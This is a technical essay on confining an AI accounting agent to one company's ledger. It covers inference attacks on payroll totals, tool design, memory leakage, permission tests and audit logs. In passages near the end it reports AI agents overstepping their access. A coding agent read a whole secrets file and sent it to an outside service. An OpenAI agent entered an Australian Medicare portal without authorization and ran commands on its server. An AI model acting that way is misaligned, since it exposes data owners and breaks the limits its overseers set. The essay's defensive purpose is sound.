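Microsoft's Data API builder sits between fixed tools and free SQL. It gives agents a few general tools for reading, totalling and changing records, and builds the SQL itself. Microsoft explains that an administrator lists the tables, views and stored procedures that agents may use and sets permissions for each. Microsoft (2026) presents this approach as safer than letting a model write SQL. It prevents some errors, but whose records come back still depends on the permissions. An administrator who exposed `gl_entry` without a policy for B would give the agent all 60,000 lines.

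According to SShadowS, version 29 of Business Central has preview tools that let an agent write its own query in AL, the product's programming language, and run it read-only on any table the user can read. An administrator has to turn these tools on. Turning them on for B's agent would remove the benefit of a short tool list, because the agent could then query anything in its permission set.

The nightly reconciliation doesn't need that freedom. It can work with one tool that returns B's cash entries for a range of dates, with supplier names included, and another that submits a draft. The server should set the company for the draft as well, so the agent can't create one in A's books. The case for `query_ledger` is stronger for the finance team's assistant, and its logged queries would show which questions come up often enough to justify a fixed tool.

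## Whether payroll and bank details leak through permitted records

A database login, a permission set or a short list of tools can keep B's agent from opening `payroll_line` and `vendor_bank_account`. Some engineers reasonably consider that sufficient, because nothing in B's ledger exposes as many salaries as one query on `payroll_line` could. Others object that a ledger records what a company paid and often whom, so the agent can find some of the same facts in records it is allowed to read.

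The objection that permitted records can reveal confidential data is older than language models. *Data Security*, an early survey, distinguishes access controls from inference controls, which aim to stop people from deducing confidential facts by combining answers. Yip's doctoral thesis at the University of California at Davis describes inference as a way to defeat a database's access controls using data the user may legitimately read.

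### Where pay and account numbers appear

Payroll staff now post B's wages as one monthly total, but suppose that until three years ago their software posted a line for each employee. One old line has the description "Salary March, M. Keller" and the amount €6,900. The agent can read this line through the login `b_recon`, which gives it access to every line and column of B's ledger.

Other permitted records can contain similar details:

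| Record | What it may show | How it got there |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger line with a supplier's name | A contractor's or director's monthly fee | B pays that person as a supplier |
| Line in the bank file | One employee's take-home pay | B pays staff individually, with "Salary" and a name in the reference |
| Payment reference | A customer's account number | The customer typed it to request a refund |
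| Attached invoice | A supplier's account number | The supplier printed it so that B could pay |

The import routine removes the account number column from the bank file, but it doesn't remove an account number that somebody typed into the payment reference. A program can find most international account numbers (IBANs) in text because they have a standard format with two check digits. Domestic account numbers are harder to find because they often look like invoice numbers.

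B can keep individual salaries out of the bank file if its bank lists the monthly pay run as a single payment. Even then, a rejected payment may come back as a separate line. A returned payment caused the €1,200 difference in B's September wages, so anyone who knew whose it was would also know the amount.

### How two totals reveal one salary

Suppose B posts a payroll total of €41,200 for five staff. One of them leaves, nothing else changes, and the next month's total is €33,900. The leaver therefore earned:

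41,200 − 33,900 = €7,300 a month

The agent needs only two ledger lines for this, and neither has a name in it. Everybody at B probably knows who left.

Denning's 1982 textbook *Cryptography and Data Security* describes the same calculation for a record added to a database. If q₁ is the total before the change and q₂ the total after it, the new record's value is q₂ − q₁. When an employee leaves and their record is removed, its value is q₁ − q₂.

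Row and column permissions don't prevent this. The row policy checks each line separately and allows both because they belong to B. The `amount` column can't be hidden because the agent needs it to match payments. Neither line stores the salary, so the database has no salary field to withhold.

Denning thought such attacks might not be serious if people who could see only statistics couldn't add or delete records, or otherwise control the changes. B's agent can't make an employee leave, so nobody can use it to choose whose salary to expose. But employees still join and leave, and anyone who knows the dates can compare the totals before and after each change.

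The result is exact only if nothing else changed. If another employee got a €300 raise in the same month, the leaver actually earned €7,600. A final payment for unused holiday would cause a different error. Partial information can still be revealing, as an example in InformIT's *Computer Security and Statistical Databases* shows. A company hires two analysts, and the salary range is $50,000 to $60,000 for those with a bachelor's degree and $60,000 to $70,000 for those with a master's. If total salaries rise by $130,000, the textbook concludes that both have a master's. (Strictly, one salary of $60,000 and one of $70,000 would also fit a bachelor's and a master's.)

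An agent might make this kind of deduction even when nobody is attacking it. If the accountant asked why wages had fallen, "Keller left, which saved €7,300 a month" would be a helpful answer, but it would also disclose Keller's salary to everyone who could read the draft.

### What the remedies cost the accountant

The group can change how it posts payroll or limit how much payroll data the agent can see. Either change makes some of the accountant's work harder.

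| Remedy | What the agent can still learn | Cost to the accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Post payroll as one total without names | A leaver's pay, by subtraction | She must ask payroll staff to explain differences |
| Hide the wages account | The wage total, from the cash account | She reconciles wages separately |
| Show wages only each quarter | Often the same difference | Errors may go unnoticed for three months |
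| Require a minimum group size | The difference between two permitted groups | She gets no wage figures for small teams |
| Remove descriptions | Dates and amounts | She matches more payments by hand |
| Mask all but the last four digits of account numbers | Which payments may share an account | She opens the supplier record to check a full number |
| Store attachments separately | Details repeated in ledger descriptions | She opens invoices herself |

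Summary posting removes names and individual amounts from new entries but not from old ones, so the agent's permission should also exclude the years when payroll staff posted individual lines.

Hiding the wages account only partly conceals payroll, because every ledger transaction has equal debits and credits. If B records €41,200 as a wage expense and pays it from the bank, the same amount appears in the cash account, which the agent has to read to do its job. Denning described the same problem in published tables, where a reader can recover a missing entry by subtracting the others from the column total. Census bureaus therefore also remove some entries that aren't sensitive, a method called cell suppression.

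For B, this means hiding the wage payment in the cash account and the bank file as well. An ordinary program could match those two lines before the agent starts and give the agent only the rest. The program should also leave out running balances, because the agent could use them to work out the hidden payment by subtraction. The accountant loses very little when the wage figures agree, but she has to investigate without the agent's help when they don't.

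A quarterly total may not hide anything. Suppose the leaver's last month is May. The total is 3 × €41,200 = €123,600 for January to March, and 2 × €41,200 + €33,900 = €116,300 for April to June. The difference is still €7,300. A longer period helps only if other changes, such as bonuses or new staff, obscure the difference.

A minimum group size fails for a similar reason. If B required at least four people in every total, the totals for five and four staff would both be allowed. In *The Tracker* (1979), Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed how to get around such a limit even when the database never changes. In their example, a database of 12 university employees refuses statistics on fewer than two people or more than ten. Dodd is the only female computer science professor. The total for all five women is $90,000, and the total for the four women other than Dodd is $75,000, so she earns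 $15,000. They concluded that severe limits on group size would make a database useless for statistics without protecting individual records.

Rounding works better for reports. To the nearest €5,000, B's two totals become €40,000 and €35,000, and the leaver could have earned almost anything up to €10,000. In *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983), Denning and Schlorer judged that combining simple limits with added inaccuracy was acceptable for many applications. That combination could suit an assistant that answers questions about wage trends. The nightly agent can't match payments using rounded amounts, so the separate program for wages is better there.

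Removing every description would also make reconciliation harder, since two customers may pay the same amount on the same day. The import routine could instead remove IBANs and staff names from descriptions but keep invoice numbers. For an attached invoice, a program can extract the number, date, total and supplier name for the agent, and leave the document where only staff can open it.

Masking all but the last four digits of a bank account number works for a person who wants to recognize the account, but it makes automatic matching unreliable. If 200 suppliers have random account numbers, the chance that at least two share the last four digits is over 85%. The accounting system should mask the number before the agent receives it.

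### Checking a payee without showing the account number

Sometimes the agent needs information that only a bank account number can provide. Suppose two suppliers each send B an invoice for €2,400, and a payment of €2,400 leaves the bank with no reference. Only the recipient's account number shows which supplier B paid. The agent could read both suppliers' numbers and compare them with the one on the payment, but it needs only the result of the comparison.

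A tool server can make the comparison instead:

```python
def payee_matches(bank_line_id, vendor_id, session):
    company = verify_token(session.token).company
    if not allow_attempt(company, bank_line_id, limit=3):
        return "limit reached"
    paid_to = original_bank_account(company, bank_line_id)
    on_file = vendor_accounts(company, vendor_id)
    return "match" if paid_to in on_file else "no match"
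```

The agent sends the server a bank line ID and a supplier ID. The server finds the recipient's account number in the original bank file, compares it with the account numbers on file for that supplier, and returns "match" or "no match". It should accept only IDs for B's suppliers and non-payroll payments. Its logs should record the two IDs and the result, but not the account numbers.

A match doesn't prove that the payment was legitimate, because a fraudster may have changed the supplier's number before B paid. The server could also compare the payment with the number on file a month earlier and flag any difference for the accountant to review.

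The function shouldn't let the agent supply an account number, because the agent could then find one by guessing. If a masked record shows the last four digits of a ten-digit number, only a million possible values remain. At 1,000 calls a second, a program could try them all in about 17 minutes. `payee_matches` takes both numbers from the group's own records, so the agent can't test a number it made up.

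Guessing a salary is much easier. Denning and colleagues showed that someone could find Dodd's by testing possible amounts, even though the database blocked direct queries about her. Suppose a function confirmed whether an employee earned a certain amount, and B paid salaries in whole hundreds from €2,000 to €12,000. There would be only 101 possible salaries. If the function also indicated whether a guess was too high or too low, seven guesses would be enough. B's agent can do its job without such a function, so the group shouldn't offer one.

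`payee_matches` still needs a limit, because without one the agent could compare every payment with every supplier. Three attempts are plenty when only two or three suppliers have invoices for the right amount. The server should count attempts for each bank line across all sessions, because a per-session limit would reset whenever the agent started a new one.

InformIT warns that refusals can also reveal information. If the server refused only when a guess was close, a refusal would reveal that the guess was close. InformIT describes a safer rule, under which a system decides whether to refuse without looking at the confidential values. The limit of three attempts follows this rule because the server counts every call, whether or not the suppliers match.

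### Copies that outlast the query

After the agent reads a salary, the database can't control what happens to the copy in the agent's context. In PrivacyPeek, Zhang and colleagues tested this by turning off an agent's tools after each task and asking it about a sensitive fact. Disclosure rates across the ten agents ranged from 17% to 58%. Some disclosures happened without any detected excess reading, so the results don't measure over-reading alone. The rate was highest, at 53% on average, when the agent could infer the fact from other data, much as the accounting agent could infer the leaver's salary.

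Confidentiality labels didn't reliably reduce disclosure. In cases where the sensitive data included one, disclosure was at least three percentage points higher for five agents and at least three points lower for only three. Adding "CONFIDENTIAL" to B's payroll descriptions would therefore be a poor substitute for removing the names.

If an agent keeps notes between sessions, a program may summarize them to save space. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), summarizing often loses the record of where each fact came from. The note "B's wages fell by €7,300 when Keller left" might remain in the summary with nothing to show that it came from payroll totals. Another employee's assistant could then find and repeat it.

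Withdrawing the agent's access to the ledger doesn't delete the note, and marking the note as invalid may not stop the agent from retrieving it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five memory systems by storing an outdated company policy and its replacement, then asking nine models to act on what each system returned. No system enforced the change in every case. Two returned both policies, one of them only after a change to its default settings. Both ranked the outdated policy above the current one, and agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The experiment didn't test salary records, but a memory system that returns invalid policies could also return invalid notes about salaries.

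The group therefore has to delete a leaked salary from the agent's notes and any summaries that contain it. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), logs and saved copies should follow the same access and deletion rules. Later deletions should also apply to a restored backup, or the salary could reappear months after someone removed it.

B's nightly agent can avoid most of this by starting each run with an empty memory. It doesn't need to remember the drafts or the list of unmatched payments, because the accounting system already holds them. The agent's logs can record row IDs instead of full descriptions and amounts, so anyone investigating an error has to look up the rows under their own permissions. This slows troubleshooting, and the group still needs a deletion date for the logs.

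### Tracking who may see a remembered fact

The finance team's assistant has more reason to keep a memory, because people may return to a question days later. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) proposes saving each fact with a list of the people who were present when the assistant learned it. The assistant can use the fact later only if everyone in the new conversation is on that list. The list for a summary of several facts includes only the people who are on every fact's list. If a payroll clerk discussed Keller's salary with the assistant in private, B's accountant wouldn't get a summary that included it.

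In a simulation of 10,000 conversation histories, no forbidden fact reached any of the 200,000 contexts that Liu's system assembled. Ordinary retrieval let forbidden facts into 82% of its contexts. Liu's system also found more of the facts that people were entitled to see, because forbidden facts weren't taking up space in the results. The system reliably keeps forbidden facts out only if identities are correct and every read from memory goes through the check. It also wouldn't restrict a salary that somebody had mentioned in front of the whole finance team.

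Sangaraju and Vissa (2026), in *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance*, a paper from October 2026, instead track the data behind each saved result. With every figure, their system stores the tables, columns and filters that produced it. When another department requests the figure, the system compares the sensitive columns used with the columns that department may read:

sensitive columns used ⊆ columns the requester may read

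If the requester lacks permission for even one column, the system looks for an older result it can return. If it finds none, it calculates and returns a new one using only permitted columns.

The researchers compared this with a shared memory that didn't check the source columns. They simulated departments requesting business figures from two databases:

| | Five-table database | Eight-table database |
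|---|---|---|
| Leaks without the check | 18.8% | 25.5% |
| Leaks with the check | 0% | 0% |
| Results reused without the check | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Results reused with the check | 82.6% | 81.5% |

The zeros follow from the design, as Sangaraju and Vissa acknowledge, because the simulation gave the system a complete record of the source columns. The more informative result is the added work, about 13 or 14 extra database queries per 100 requests. The check took less than 14 millionths of a second even in the slowest test. The leak rates without the check depend on the simulated requests, so they don't estimate how often a real finance team would see forbidden data.

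Incomplete records weakened the protection considerably. When the system recorded only half the columns, 16.3% of requests to the smaller database still leaked, almost as many as without the check. Leaks disappeared once it recorded 75% of the columns for the smaller database and 90% for the larger one. Sangaraju and Vissa recommend recording at least 90%, and prefer to have a program read the columns from each SQL query rather than rely on the agent to report them. They tried such a program with a real agent and found no leaks, but the test had only nine exchanges.

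Views and stored procedures can hide columns from that program. If a view called `monthly_costs` used `payroll_line`, the program might record only the name of the view. Sangaraju and Vissa say their system would block too much in such cases, because it treats a result as fully sensitive when it can't identify the columns. But that works only if the program detects that columns are hidden. If it treated `monthly_costs` as an ordinary table, the payroll figure could still leak.

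The design also doesn't cover inference from several permitted results. Suppose a payroll assistant uses `payroll_line` to calculate B's average monthly pay, €8,240, and saves the result. When B's accountant asks for the average, the system withholds the saved figure because she can't read `payroll_line`. Her assistant can still divide the ledger's €41,200 total by five and give her the same figure.

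## How to show that the limit holds

Suppose an auditor asks the group to show that B's agent can't read salaries. The administrator could print the grants and policies for `b_recon` and have a colleague review and sign them. Or a program could sign in with the agent's credentials, request a salary and save the refusal. Engineers disagree about whether the reviewed configuration is enough evidence or only the refusal counts.

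A review of the login's permissions covers requests that nobody would think to include in a test. If the complete list of what the login can read contains only the ledger and a view of supplier names, no query will reach the payroll, however it is worded. But a reviewer can miss that the agent connects under a different login, or that it has inherited a permission the admin page doesn't show. In the Supabase case, a reviewer who looked only at the row policies would have approved them, although they didn't apply to the agent's identity. One test request under that identity would have exposed the problem.

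Tests have to show that the accounting system or the database refuses forbidden requests. If the agent declines to tell a tester an employee's salary, its account may still have full access to the payroll. An ordinary program should therefore send the test requests using the agent's account, without involving the model. The program doesn't have to repeat them thousands of times, as in tests of a model's behaviour, because a database applies the same permissions to the same query until somebody changes them.

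The group should do both, using the review to decide what to test. If the two disagree, it should believe the test.

### Listing what the login can read

In PostgreSQL, these queries cover the permissions that `b_recon` gets from other roles and from `PUBLIC` as well as its own:

```sql
-- Tables and views in which b_recon may read at least one column
SELECT c.oid::regclass AS object
FROM pg_class c
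WHERE c.relkind IN ('r', 'p', 'v', 'm', 'f')
  AND c.relnamespace NOT IN ('pg_catalog'::regnamespace,
                             'information_schema'::regnamespace)
  AND has_any_column_privilege('b_recon', c.oid, 'SELECT');

-- Roles to which b_recon belongs, directly or through another role
SELECT rolname FROM pg_roles
WHERE pg_has_role('b_recon', oid, 'MEMBER');

-- Functions it may run that use their owner's permissions
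SELECT oid::regprocedure FROM pg_proc
WHERE prosecdef AND has_function_privilege('b_recon', oid, 'EXECUTE');
```

The first query should return `gl_entry` and `b_vendor_name`, and the second should return only `b_recon`. The third should return nothing, or only functions that the administrator has checked. These queries don't show which rows `b_recon` can access. To check whether the row policy applies, the administrator can sign in as `b_recon` and run `SELECT row_security_active('gl_entry')`, then read the policy's condition in the `pg_policies` view.

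In Business Central, the administrator should open the Effective Permissions page for A and C as well as B. In Entra, the list should include roles the agent gets through groups, including groups inside other groups. The administrator should also decode a token Entra issued to the agent, since permissions inherited from a blueprint appear there.

Usage logs can help with the review. AWS recommends its Access Analyzer, which proposes narrower policies based on what an identity has done. A permission the agent has never used can probably be removed, unless it's for a yearly task. But if the agent has been reading the payroll by mistake, the logs will make that permission look necessary.

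### What policy analysis can prove

A program can also check the policies by treating them as logic. It looks for any row that meets two conditions at once:

the policies allow `b_recon` to read the row, and `entity_id` ≠ 'B'

If the program finds that no such row can exist, it has proved that the policies confine the login to B, whatever query the login runs and whatever anyone later adds to the ledger.

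Take the mistake that the second, restrictive policy guards against, in which somebody adds an ordinary policy with the condition `true`. PostgreSQL then applies this combined condition:

```sql
(entity_id = 'B' OR true) AND entity_id = 'B'
```

The part in brackets is always true, so the condition reduces to `entity_id = 'B'` and the proof succeeds. Without the restrictive policy, only the part in brackets remains, and the program can produce one of A's lines as a counterexample. A test would find this mistake too, but the proof becomes more useful when dozens of policies have overlapping conditions and nobody can test every combination.

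The proof holds only if the program interprets the policies exactly as the database does and those policies are the ones in force. The agent also has to use the login that the program analysed, and that login can't be exempt from the policies. The data have to be labelled correctly, because if an import gives one of A's lines the value `B`, the policy will allow the agent to read it. The proof covers only one database, so it can't rule out the agent reading a spreadsheet of salaries in a shared folder.

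### Exports, reporting copies and stored passwords

Finding such routes requires looking beyond the accounting system. The search should start with the machine that runs the agent's program and list every file, stored password and network address the program can reach.

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a coding agent whose instructions sent it to a settings file for a single GitLab access token. The file also contained production passwords and a token for an internal HR system. The agent read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks and sent the contents to an outside AI service each time. NordLayer, the security vendor that reported the incident, also described a company whose MCP connection kept an assistant out of internal documents. An employee asked whether an API token would work instead, and the token worked.

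B's agent would have the same problem if the file with its database password also held the password for the payroll software. The agent could then read salaries even if every permission of `b_recon` were correct. The group should store the agent's credentials separately from all others, and allow the agent's program to connect only to the database, the accounting system and the model.

Reporting copies can expose more data than a dashboard shows. FedScoop's *A Microsoft dashboard can provide access to underlying data* describes nearly 50 government dashboards, built with Microsoft's Power BI, that had sensitive-looking column names and left the underlying data open to API requests. At least three agencies confirmed that they might have exposed personal information this way. Microsoft considers the access a feature and holds data owners responsible for what their dashboards contain. An agent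 that can send web requests could use the same route, though no agent was involved in these cases. If the finance director has a dashboard of wage costs by department, somebody should check whether its data source contains individual salaries.

### The Medicare portal and the missing check

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines got into an Australian government system on which it had no account. After failing to get some of the data it was looking for, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal for health statistics, and retrieved files that weren't public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

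The public account describes the missing check only in general terms. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found that the portal's archived code directed visitors to a guest address that needed no login. He suggested the agent might have gone where the site sent it, and the files it wrote might have been ordinary chart images. But Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI said its model had found a way to "make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface". The model also read program files and settings, created a small test file on the server, and read it back.

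By that account, the server let anonymous visitors do more than request reports. The guest address may explain why the agent needed no password, but it doesn't explain the test file. The quoted passages don't name the faulty function or setting, and neither side had released the agent's activity logs when Martin wrote. An outside engineer therefore can't tell from the passages whether the cause was a wrong setting or a software flaw. OpenAI did acknowledge in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed government websites without authorization.

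A list of the agent's permissions on the portal would have been empty, so the group should also test what its systems return to a program with no credentials. Elsewhere in Australia, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the 'best'*, OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key associated with a health reporting system in Victoria and used it to retrieve configuration information and survey statistics. That system may have checked the key correctly, but somebody had left the key where an agent could find it.

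### A test plan for B

The test program should connect as the agent does, using the same credential, machine and connection pool. Its first query should be `SELECT session_user, current_user`, and both values should be `b_recon`. An administrator who tests by signing in under a personal login and switching to `b_recon` would not notice if the pool connects everyone as one powerful user.

The agent reads the ledger through its database login and submits drafts through the accounting system, so the plan covers both. The second-to-last column lists a permitted request to run alongside each forbidden one.

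| Forbidden request | Expected result | Permitted request | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count A's lines in `gl_entry` | 0 | Count B's lines: 4,000 | The row policy is missing, or the login is exempt from it |
| Join the bill B paid for A to `b_vendor_name` | The payment, without a supplier name | Join one of B's ordinary payments: the name appears | The view has lost its filter for B |
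| Count the rows in `payroll_line` | Permission denied | Read B's monthly wage total in the ledger | The login, a parent role or `PUBLIC` has access to pay |
| Count the rows in `vendor_bank_account` | Permission denied | Read one of B's supplier names | The agent could copy account numbers |
| Request payslips from the accounting system with a token that has no payroll scope | Status 403 | Request B's drafts with the same token | The system accepts any genuine token |
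| Request B's drafts with last night's token | Status 401 | Repeat the request with a new token | A stolen token works after it expires |
| Request B's drafts with no token | Status 401 | The same | Anyone who can reach the interface can read the drafts |
| Count the rows in a new table, `staff_loan` | Permission denied | Count B's ledger lines again | A default grant or a broad role covers new tables |

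The permitted requests help distinguish a working limit from a broken connection. If the agent's password had expired, the database would reject every request, and the payroll and bank tests would all appear to pass. The permitted requests would fail too, so the program could report the run as invalid.

The test should also check the exact error code, because PostgreSQL returns `42501` for a missing permission and `42P01` for a table it can't find. If a developer renamed `payroll_line`, the old test would get `42P01`, which doesn't show whether the agent can read the renamed table. Similarly, a count of zero for A doesn't show that the policy works if A has no entries, so the administrator should run the same count under a login that is allowed to see A's entries.

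The tests count rows because a failed `SELECT *` doesn't prove that the agent is locked out of a table. `SELECT *` fails if even one column is off limits, so it could fail on `payroll_line` while the agent could still read every amount. A count fails only if the login can read none of the columns.

For the last test, the administrator should create `staff_loan` under the role that normally creates tables, such as the one used by the accounting software's updates. PostgreSQL's default grants depend on which role creates the table, so the agent might be unable to read a test table made under a personal login but still be able to read the next table an update adds.

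A program can write many of the tests. It can read the names of all tables and views from PostgreSQL's catalog, leave out the two the agent needs, and try to count the rows in each of the others. Every new table then gets a test automatically. If the agent used fixed tools, the program would instead call each tool with A's identifiers in every input, and add a company input to tools that don't have one.

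### Marker records

A marker record is a fake record that somebody plants where the agent should never find it. Payroll staff might add an employee called "Ilse Probe-4471" to `payroll_line`, and A's accountant might add a ledger line with the description `MARKER-A-7Q2F`. A program then searches for those strings in the agent's query results, drafts, logs and saved notes.

Markers can reveal routes that a permission test misses. If a nightly job copies the payroll into a spreadsheet, it copies Ilse Probe too. If her name later appears in a draft, the agent or something it relies on has read payroll data, even though `b_recon` can't open the table. Each copy should have its own extra marker, so that investigators can tell which one the agent reached.

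A false employee in a live payroll can end up with a payslip or an entry in a tax return. Payroll staff should mark her as inactive with no pay, and A's ledger marker should have an amount of zero. The auditors need to know about both. A total contains no text to search for, so in a test copy the marker can have an unusual amount instead of zero, such as €1,000,003.17. If B's cash total there is wrong by exactly that amount, it includes A's line.

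The absence of a marker is only weak evidence that the limit holds, because the agent may have read other people's salaries but not Ilse's. Markers also can't detect a salary that the agent works out from two permitted totals.

### What the access log should record

The group needs tests to show what the agent's identity can reach, because a log only records what it did reach. Six months without a payroll query could mean either that the agent had no access or that it had full access and hadn't used it. The group also needs the log, to notice unusual reading between tests and to find out afterwards which records leaked.

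An entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-08T02:14:09Z",
  "identity": "b_recon",
  "on_behalf_of": null,
  "scope": "B: ledger, supplier names",
  "objects": ["gl_entry", "b_vendor_name"],
  "rows_returned": 212,
  "result": "allowed"
}
```

`objects` should list every table and view in a join, and `on_behalf_of` identifies the user when there is one. The row count makes an unfiltered query easy to spot, since no query by this agent should return more than about 4,000 ledger lines. PostgreSQL's ordary log doesn't record row counts, but the pgAudit extension can.

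Refused queries should also trigger an alert. The nightly job never needs `payroll_line`, so a refused query on that table means that the model made a mistake or that someone may have put an instruction in a payment reference. The refusal kept the data safe, but the accountant should still check the text the agent read just before the query.

The Medicare case shows how long unauthorized access can go unnoticed. The agent entered the portal on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI had documented the incident by August 12, after a review of past agent runs, and emailed the government on September 10, 83 days after the agent got in. The prime minister said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government has since decided to make AI companies report such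 incidents immediately, as Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports, but a company that keeps its own logs doesn't have to wait for such a report.

Two surveys suggest that poor logging and slow detection are common. 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in late May and early June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, agents at about four in ten organizations reached data no one had approved, and across the survey they accessed roughly twice the approved amount. One network administrator described an outage involving an agent with an expired credential. Finding the cause took a long time because the company had almost no audit trail for non-human accounts.

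A written policy is weak evidence that the limit holds. In Delinea's October 2026 report, 99.7% of the IT and security leaders surveyed had a formal policy on the data that AI tools could access. Yet fewer than one in five organizations noticed the most recent out-of-scope access while it was happening, and detection often took a day or longer, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*. Only 36% of IT respondents could always trace an agent's access to sensitive data to the person who authorized it.

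Both firms sell products for controlling access, and the figures are self-reported. A company with poor logs can't be sure that its agents read twice as much as anyone approved, so that number is probably a rough guess. Respondents are more likely to know how long they took to discover an incident, although they can't count the incidents they never found.

### When to repeat the tests

A test result applies only to the configuration at the time, so the group should run the plan again after any of these changes:

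- a new table, column or view, including one added by a software update
- a change to the agent's role, groups or credentials
- a new tool, or a new version of an old one
- a new export, reporting copy or connection pool

People don't always mention such changes, so the group also needs to check on a schedule. AWS recommends checking quarterly for permissions that have drifted from the intended ones. With that schedule alone, an accidental grant could last about three months. SC Media's opinion article *Why teams must take a least-privileged access approach in the AI era* argues that periodic checks aren't enough for agents and that security teams should monitor agents continuously.

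For B's agent, the group can come close to that with little effort, because the requests in the plan take seconds. A program could run them at 1:55 every night and start the agent only if the system refused every forbidden request and answered every permitted one. The test would then normally find an accidental grant in less than a day, and the access log would cover changes made during the run. A person has to search for exports and stored passwords, so a quarterly schedule is more realistic for that check.
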